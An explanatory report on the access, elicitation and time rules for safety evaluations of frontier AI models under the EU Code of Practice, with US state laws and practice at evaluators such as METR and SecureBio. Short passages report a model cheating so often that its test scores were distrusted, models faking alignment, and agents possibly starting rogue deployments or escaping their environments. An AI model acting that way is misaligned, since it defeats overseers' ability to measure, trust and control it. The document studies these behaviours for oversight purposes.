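# Access, elicitation and time requirements for safety evaluations of frontier AI models

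## The rules on evaluating frontier models and whom they bind

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A safety evaluation, usually one of several, tests whether such a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by coaching a novice through making a pathogen or by breaking into a computer network on its own. Some evaluations measure capabilities, meaning what the model can do. Others measure propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a model scores low if the tester is weak, and that low score can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

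The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), the European Union's voluntary code, lists evaluation methods that range from question-and-answer sets and practical tasks to red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and uplift studies, which typically compare how people do at a task with and without the model's help. It also lists "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. The Code also requires open-ended probing for behaviour that the planned tests were not designed to find.

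The company that develops a model and places it on the market, called the "provider" in EU law, normally has its own evaluation team and may also let an outside organisation test the model. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models, and Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, run its own evaluations. The provider's staff know the model and can access every version of it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they rely on the provider for nearly everything they need to test the model.

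Providers that have signed the Code (signatories) use test results to help decide whether to release a model. Each signatory defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Testers establish which tier the model has reached. The signatory then applies a safety margin, which must allow for under-elicitation, where the testers' methods are too weak to reveal the model's full ability. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Signatories also gather incident data, published research and expert opinion to inform the decision.

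### From Article 55 to the Code

The binding rule is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The clause does not specify how long testing must last or how much access evaluators must have, and it does not require outside evaluators.

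The Code fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, Safety and Security, concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk; the drafting chairs, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, gave OpenAI's o3 as an example from 2025. The chapter names four risks that every such provider has to assess:

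- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers can rely on it until European standards take effect, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. But the Code is not itself law, and one of its stated objectives notes that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory that follows every measure therefore has a strong case but could still be found non-compliant.

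### What signing changes, and who has signed

Article 55 binds a provider whether or not it signs the Code, but a signatory can show that it complies by pointing to its adherence to the Code. The European Commission says this method brings less administrative burden and more legal certainty than others. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines.

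A provider that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In practice, it has to make its own case that its evaluations reflect the state of the art. It does not have to match every measure in the Code, though a regulator will probably use the Code for comparison because it is detailed.

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, 2025), so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta declined to sign in the summer of 2025 and was still absent from the list a year later, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and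 Moonshot. Fewer than 21 companies run evaluations under the safety chapter, because most developers of general-purpose models have no frontier models.

Providers have owed the Article 55 duties since 2 August 2025. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 for new models and begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties started. So when providers tested the models they released between August 2025 and July 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce these duties.

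### What Appendix 3 requires

The evaluation rules are in Appendix 3 of the safety chapter. They apply to the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before placing a model on the market, and again after certain later changes. Lighter checks during development do not have to follow them.

| Part of Appendix 3 | What the signatory must ensure | Main qualification or detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
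| 3.1 Rigour | Evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | The glossary defines each and suggests ways to demonstrate it |
| 3.2 Elicitation | Testers use at least state-of-the-art techniques to bring out what the model can do or tends to do | They must at least match the skill of likely misusers and the way customers will use the model |
| 3.3 Safeguard testing | Evaluations check whether refusal training, filters and other safeguards work, including under attack | The depth depends on how far the release decision relies on a given safeguard |
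| 3.4 Teams and resources | Qualified teams have adequate access, information, time, computing power, staff and engineering support | Access extends, as appropriate, to model internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards; 20 business days is the example period |
| 3.5 Outside evaluators | Independent external evaluators test the model too, with the resources listed in 3.4 | Exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator |

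Samwald and colleagues wrote the list of resources in Appendix 3.4 for "model evaluation teams" in general, including a provider's own staff. Appendix 3.5 extends the same access, information, time and other resources to independent external evaluators. A provider that gives its own biosecurity team a few days with a nearly finished model, and no engineer to fix broken test runs, therefore has a problem under the Code even if its external evaluator is satisfied. The signatory must also describe to the AI Office what each kind of team received, although it can let external evaluators report their part directly.

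Appendix 3.4 also defines a qualified team as one that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Members can show this with a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method they developed, or three years' work in the field, but none of these is compulsory.

### The words that set the standard

Much of Appendix 3 turns on a handful of ordinary-looking words, and the glossary gives several of them a special meaning.

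"Best practice" is whatever providers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. "State of the art" is a higher standard, the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Suppose every large provider tests for hacking ability with the same modest set of tools, while published research shows that a better set doubles the score. A provider that used the modest set would fall short of Appendix 3.2, even if it met best practice. The standard also changes over time, so elicitation methods that were state of the art in August 2025 may no longer be.

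"Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer. This is closer to a test of need than to the discretion that "as appropriate" often signals in everyday contracts. Under one recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under other recitals, however, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and a provider that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently deserves credit for it.

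"Including" introduces an open-ended list whose items are "the minimum required", while "such as" and "e.g." introduce only examples. Appendix 3.2 refers to eliciting a model "such as by" fine-tuning it or adapting its tools, so no single technique on that list is mandatory. Appendix 3.4 is harder to interpret. It requires evaluation teams to have adequate access "including, as appropriate," access to the listed model internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. "Including" makes these items a minimum, but "as appropriate" makes that minimum less strict.

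A provider could argue that the phrase leaves the choice to its judgement. The better reading seems to be that it can withhold an item only when the team does not need that item for the risk and the method at hand. That fits the glossary and the recital under which signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, but it is still an interpretation. The glossary also does not define "adequate", the word that governs access.

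Some of these questions can be settled without a court. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and they have agreed to read the chapter together with any guidance the Office issues. They must also record why they relied on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative, and give the Office that record if it asks.

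### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Appendix 3.1 has three parts, which the glossary borrows from experimental science.

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of methodological flaws. The classic flaw is contamination, where test material leaks into a model's training data. If virology questions have leaked, the model may recall the answers, and its score would then overstate what it can work out. Test authors guard against this by putting a "canary string", a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and keep them out of training.

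External validity is how well a test result predicts a model's behaviour outside the test. A model might take over a small simulated network where no defender is watching and no alarm goes off. That is some evidence of hacking ability, but it does not settle whether the model could do the same to a bank. The Code suggests a fairly modest remedy, which is to vary the test environment and document how it differs from the real one.

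An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results using the same data and code under the same conditions. A signatory can show that its evaluation is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough of the test items, code and elicitation methods to rerun it.

An evaluation can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. For example, a contaminated question set gives the same wrong result every time anyone runs it. A study of novices working in a real laboratory may be the best available guide to the outside world, but it is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Appendix 3.1 requires all three qualities and gives no rule for trading one against another, so in practice a signatory will probably need several evaluations for each risk.

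### State laws in the United States

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for roughly 40% of the country's AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The laws share most of their wording. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. None sets a minimum level of model access or a minimum testing period.

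California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions outside evaluators twice, both times in disclosure requirements. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluator could comply by saying so, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarised the second requirement as covering third-party evaluators "if any". A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law omitted this requirement.

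The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same two provisions. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the use of third parties, which is slightly stricter than California's wording but still only requires disclosure. Governor Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. More specific duties could therefore follow.

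Under the disclosure rules in both states, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework promises outside testing before every major release, a developer that skips the test breaks the law. In New York, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken this obligation by making its promises vague. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so early access for testers does not trigger the reports that a release would.

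Illinois is the exception on audits. Didech introduced HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which included third-party audits, but the bill that became law was SB 315. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, though the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* slightly overstates the law's reach by calling it the first state law to require independent safety audits "of frontier AI models".

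The yearly audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the developer's compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit section does not require the auditor to test a model or the developer to provide one for testing, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran its promised evaluations without testing the model. As in California and New York, whether an outside evaluator tests the model depends on what the developer has chosen to put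 in its framework.

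## Deciding whether a full evaluation and an outside evaluator are required

Before planning tests, a signatory must decide whether an event requires a full risk assessment, with evaluations that meet Appendix 3, or only a lighter check. If the full assessment is required, the signatory must also decide, separately for each systemic risk, whether outside evaluators must take part.

### When the full assessment is due

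Measure 1.2 of the safety chapter requires signatories to run lighter checks, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each signatory sets its own "trigger points" for these checks and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. A trigger point could be a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or a wider group of users. Depending on the results, the signatory tests more broadly or deeply, or moves to the full assessment.

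In the full assessment, the signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. Measures 1.2 and 7.6 together determine when this is due:

| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model reaches a trigger point | Lighter check | At the trigger point |
| The provider places a model on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release |
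| The provider changes the model in a way that undermines its safety case | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change goes live |
| An incident or outside development undermines the safety case | Full assessment and updated report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass, and the model is still among the provider's most capable on the market | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months |

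A change or incident counts only if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially undermined the case for calling the risks acceptable. Extra training, a new tool or more computing power per answer could do that. An incident involving another company's similar model or a better evaluation method developed elsewhere could too, so a signatory may have to reassess a model it has not changed.

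A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified. A signatory can also reuse any part of the model's earlier assessments that is still appropriate.

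### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Appendix 2 sets out when a model poses no materially greater risk than one already on the market. The comparison is between one version of each model and covers one systemic risk at a time.

The signatory first needs a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions. The model must have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for any other model if the signatory has everything it would need to assess it in full, including the parameters, so a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risk is unacceptable.

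The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario, meaning no new way for the model to bring about the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
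- No known difference between the models, for example in design, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has risen.

Benchmark scores are noisy, and a signatory may have limited information about the reference model. It has to allow for both with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This requirement is in tension with the tolerance for negligible errors. A new model can pass with a score slightly above the old one's, but similar scores on a small, noisy test are weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

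If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another one or to bring the newer model under all the Code's requirements, including any parts of the assessment it had skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime only if its risks still look acceptable. If the reason the reference model lost its status also undermines the newer model's safety case, the signatory must update the newer model's report within a reasonable time, which could be much less than six months.

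In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gave the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at once. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, Campos said, it has "very few specific things to do" for them. The exemption in the text is narrower than this suggests. The status removes the duties to use outside evaluators and to give them access after release, along with some reporting and publication duties. No clause excuses the provider's own staff from evaluating the smaller models, though a recital lets them scale their scrutiny to the risk.

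### The two exceptions to outside evaluation

Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. One exception covers models that are similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, paraphrases this as a model "already proven comparably safe", which is too strong because the signatory makes the judgement itself and justifies it to the AI Office in the Model Report.

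The other exception is for a signatory that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any it identifies. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the 20 business days it suggests for the evaluation.

A signatory that uses the search exception must take the lack of outside results into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give no formula for this. The most obvious way is through the safety margin. The signatory could treat a risk tier as reached at a lower score than usual, add safeguards, or begin with a small group of users. If it releases the model exactly as it would have with a reassuring outside report, it has probably not met the requirement.

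### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a model called Heron 4, which has been through a full assessment. It now plans a point release, Heron 4.1, with extra training on software tasks and the same safeguards. Its light-weight benchmarks give these invented scores:

| Benchmark | Heron 4 | Heron 4.1 | Main risk concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General coding (500 tasks) | 71% | 73% | Cyber offence, loss of control |
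| Hacking (200 tasks) | 38% | 55% | Cyber offence |
| Laboratory biology | 44% | 43% | Biological weapons |
| Persuasion | 52% | 52% | Harmful manipulation |

The company must do a full assessment of Heron 4.1 before release, because a 17-point jump in hacking undermines the old safety case. This applies whether the company calls it a new model or a new version of Heron 4.

The coding gain is hard to interpret. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.8. The true change could plausibly range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The company can narrow that range by repeating the runs or comparing the two models task by task. Otherwise, it should ask whether a gain of 8 points would materially raise any risk. If not, it can disregard the increase.

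The hacking gain is much larger than noise would explain, so Heron 4.1 is not similarly safe for cyber offence and outside evaluators must test it. For biological weapons and manipulation, the scores are the same or lower, and the company knows of no relevant difference. If it has also allowed for noise in those scores, it doesn't need an outside evaluator for either risk, though its own staff must still assess both.

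No benchmark in the table directly measures the risk of loss of control, but a model that is better at hacking may also be better at breaking out of the environment its developer runs it in. Better hacking ability is a known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk, so the company should look for outside evaluators for loss of control as well.

Suppose the company finds a cyber evaluator but, after a public call, can't find anyone qualified to test for loss of control. Its own team scores Heron 4.1 at 42 on an autonomy test, and the next risk tier in its framework starts at 50. Adding the usual margin of 5 points gives 47, which is below the tier. If the company widens the margin to 10 because no outsider has checked the result, the total is 52, and the company has to treat the tier as reached. It then needs any safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier before it can release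 the model.

Two months after release, researchers discover that Heron 4 can coach novices through a dangerous laboratory procedure. If Heron 4 no longer counts as a safe reference model for biological weapons, the exemption for Heron 4.1 lapses unless the company finds another reference model within six months. The outside cyber evaluation is unaffected.

### Access for outside evaluators after release

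Measure 3.5 (not to be confused with Appendix 3.5) creates a separate duty once a model is on the market. The signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This includes access to both versions' chains of thought where these exist. The signatory can provide access through an API (a connection for software), on its own premises or hardware, or by letting anyone download the model.

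Only similarly safe or safer models are exempt. A provider that found no outside evaluator before release must still give outside evaluators access to the model afterwards, so the company in the example must provide access for evaluating both cyber offence and loss of control.

Signatories choose among applicants but must publish suitable selection criteria. They may not train on the evaluators' test inputs or outputs without permission. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone and not using findings to make threats. Evaluators must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, but the signatory normally can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

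These protections make Measure 3.5 useful for catching what the first round of tests missed. It cannot replace testing before release, because it applies when the model is already in use. It also sets no deadline for granting access. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) suggested 30 days from a formal request as a performance indicator, but the drafters later dropped all such indicators.

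### How the duty changed between drafts

The first draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, from November 2024, called for independent expert assessments throughout a model's lifecycle, according to DLA Piper (2024). A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) adds that the AI Office or third-party evaluators could carry them out.

The drafters reported a month later that providers had objected, arguing that the field of outside assessors was too young for strict mandates, that the work could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the rule might become a system of pre-approval. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing before deployment. The second draft required outside assessment before release only if the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk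 itself. To address the worry about pre-approval, the drafters clarified that providers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

The second draft also defined models as similar if most AI safety researchers would expect them to have "a very similar risk profile". A provider in doubt could ask the AI Office.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment the default unless a model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". An unsigned industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. It argued that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, that there were few expert assessors, and that no one had yet established criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. It proposed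 that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risk, the provider lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2025). Küsters, of the think tank cep, found the role of external evaluations still unclear in the Code's third draft (*Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*).

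The final text kept outside evaluation as the default. The industry's legal point has some merit, since Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, but the Code binds only companies that choose to sign it. The shortage of assessors is a good reason for the search exception but a weaker one for making the whole duty optional. The final similarity test is stricter than the second draft's in one respect, because a provider can no longer compare its model with any model on the EU market, only with one it knows well. But the drafters removed the separate trigger for providers without enough in-house expertise.

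### How easily providers could overuse the exceptions

Much of the "similarly safe" test depends on what the signatory foresees and knows, so a company that investigates less will find fewer differences. Weak benchmarks make this worse, because two models that both score 98% on an easy test may still differ in how dangerous they are. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out such tests, and the second draft explicitly ruled out "saturated" ones.

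Small increases in capability could also add up. Suppose a provider makes five point releases, each slightly more capable than the last, and compares each only with the one before it. Every step might look minor even though the fifth release is clearly more dangerous than the original, and no outside evaluator would have tested any of the five. Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid this. One could argue that a model that skipped outside evaluation has not "completed" the full assessment and so cannot serve as a reference, but the wording is open to dispute. A careful provider would compare every release with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

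A provider could also abuse the search exception by advertising late, paying little or demanding terms that no serious evaluator would accept, and then reporting that nobody suitable came forward. The words "early" and "promptly" guard against this, but the Code defines neither, and the 20-day call is only an example. Read literally, Measure 7.4 requires a provider to justify a failed search only if no outside evaluator took part at all, so a provider that used one outside evaluator for cyber risks might not have to explain why none tested for loss of control.

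The public may never learn how often providers use the "similarly safe" exception, because a model with that status is also exempt from the requirement to publish a summary of its Model Report. The AI Office receives the full justification and can challenge it. But in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs warned that the Office had few staff and constantly faced urgent deadlines, and backed a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

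## Appointing outside evaluators and agreeing their terms

When a systemic risk requires outside testing, the signatory must find an evaluator who qualifies under the Code and agree a contract with them. The Code is fairly specific about who qualifies but sets few rules for the contract. Contract terms varied widely in 2026, even between evaluators working for the same company.

### Who qualifies

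Appendix 3.5 calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". To count as one, an evaluator must have:

- significant expertise in the risk it will test for
- skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs to see any
- independence, meaning no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and freedom to reach its own conclusions

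Few people have both subject expertise and evaluation skill. A virologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work but may not know how to connect the model to the right tools, and a machine-learning engineer often has the opposite problem. Most evaluators will therefore need a team that combines the two. The indicative qualifications in Appendix 3.4 can help a signatory check that a team has both, though someone with an unusual background can still qualify.

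Anthropic also expects evaluators to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned with its developer's aims, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An evaluator's past reports may show this skill, which a CV will not. For example, in June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, declined to treat its own measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust because the model had cheated so often.

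Information security matters because attackers who obtained an evaluator's credentials could steal the model's weights or remove its safety controls, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The danger is greatest when the evaluator can see or change the model's internals. In a project that Google supported, the think tank RUSI (2026) drew up a matrix of access types and security risks that could help a signatory decide how much security to demand.

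METR (2026) describes its six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A signatory should ask about an evaluator's past incidents as well as its policies.

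### Money, free access and staff ties

Free access to the model under test cannot disqualify an evaluator, because the Code obliges signatories to provide it. Free usage for other work is more of a problem, because an evaluator that relies on it has a reason not to annoy the company providing it. METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, uses the access and tokens (units of model usage) that companies give it for general research and engineering as well as evaluations.

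METR avoids the larger problem of payment by running on donations, and it refuses donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can afford this policy, but most evaluators probably can't.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no funding for other assessments. It discloses whether it was funded and never accepts money that depends on the results. This seems compatible with the Code, which rules out financial dependence but does not ban payment. A contract that supplied most of an evaluator's income would be harder to reconcile with the Code. The Code sets no percentage of income at which payment becomes dependence, so the signatory has to judge.

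A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the industry's Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. If the companies did not control individual grants, a company could no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee, though the industry as a whole would still be funding its own assessments.

Staff ties are harder to avoid because many people with the right skills have worked at a frontier company. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket exclusion impractical. They prefer disclosure and a cooling-off period before evaluators join a company they assessed or one of its competitors. They point to US banking, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The Code has no such waiting period. Anthropic's requirements rule out evaluators who hold a stake in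 the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). A signatory would be wise to apply that rule to individual team members too.

An evaluator can pass all these checks and still depend on the company for its next chance to test a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says independence depends on the whole arrangement, including who controls the computing power, who grants access and whether the evaluator can publish. It recommends written access terms that last several years. Such terms are at least as valuable as a rule about fees, because a company that has promised three years of access can't quietly drop an evaluator after one bad report.

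### What the contract should settle

The company and the evaluator first need to agree what the evaluator will do. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. OpenAI lets outside teams apply their own methods in open-ended testing, which it calls "independent lab work".

Appendix 3.5 requires the evaluator to test the model, so reviewing the provider's own results is not enough. Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful checks on the company's reasoning, but neither would satisfy Appendix 3.5 without separate testing. In one, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from automated research and expected the company to update the public report. In an earlier one, METR (2026) read an unredacted report and judged whether Anthropic's redactions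 were justified.

Since nobody can predict everything an evaluator will need, Charnock and colleagues recommend that there be a procedure for requesting more access and that the company give specific reasons for any refusal. They also suggest a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

The contract must also specify who may see the results. The AI Office should be among them, because the signatory's Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A signatory that agreed to unusually strict secrecy could weaken its own evidence of compliance. Courts may also get access regardless of the contract. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators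 promise to tell the company about any such demand where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment.

Publication terms are mostly open to negotiation. The Code limits publication delays to 30 business days under Measure 3.5, which covers research on models already on the market. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for tests before release, so a provider could ask for a long delay or a broad right to redact without breaching an explicit rule.

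The Code is much firmer about test data, forbidding signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without express permission. Without this ban, test questions could end up in a later model's training data, or the company could study them and prepare the model for them. In addition to using contracts, SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private, withholds the answers to others and gives companies only summary scores, so that they can't train models for specific tasks.

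This ban can conflict with a company's wish to monitor how evaluators use sensitive access. Charnock and colleagues recommend activity logs and systems that detect unusual behaviour, but logs detailed enough to detect theft may also contain the test questions. The evaluator can consent to logging, but the contract should then limit who reads the logs, for what purpose and for how long.

### AEF-1 compared with the Code

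Evaluators have also written their own standard, *AEF-1*, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and version 1 dates from December 2025. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published an account of how it applies each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it | Nearest rule in the Code |
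| --- | --- | --- |
| Access and resources | Requests a near-final model and a version without safety training or filters; reports publicly if access fell short | The signatory must provide adequate access, information, time and other resources |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and other conflicts; accepts no payment tied to results and no developer control | No financial, operational or management dependence; no duty on the evaluator to disclose its funding publicly |
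| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up of its public reports | The evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions |
| Methods and results | Publishes its scores, test settings, the model versions it used and how long it had them | The signatory must report the details to the AI Office |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous or proprietary material; states whether redactions affect its conclusions; gives developers no power to hide bad results | The evaluator must protect confidential information; no explicit limit on redactions before release |

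The biggest difference is who takes on the duties. AEF-1 is for evaluators, who can promise to disclose their funding but can't make a company hand over a model. SecureBio can only "request" a version without safeguards, while a signatory has a duty to provide one where appropriate. AEF-1's publication rules offer the public more. A signatory could combine the two by writing AEF-1's rules on redaction and disclosure into its contract.

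### Publication terms in practice

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before it was published. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

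Terms like these become more restrictive as evaluators get more access. An evaluator who sees only the public model can publish everything. Seeing internal incident reports as well may lead to better conclusions, but the evaluator then needs permission to share them. Good faith seems to have been enough in this case, but the public has no way to check whether it would have been enough if the results had been worse.

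METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which it assessed four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rather than a particular release. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally.

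METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

This design suits risks from internal use, which can arise before a release or without one. It fits Appendix 3.5 less well, because the Code requires an assessment of each new model before it goes on the market. A signatory could use the findings in its assessment of loss of control, but it would still need outside tests of the model it planned to release.

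METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to approve the report. Any company could have left the project without public notice until it approved what METR would disclose about it, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact anything non-public about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

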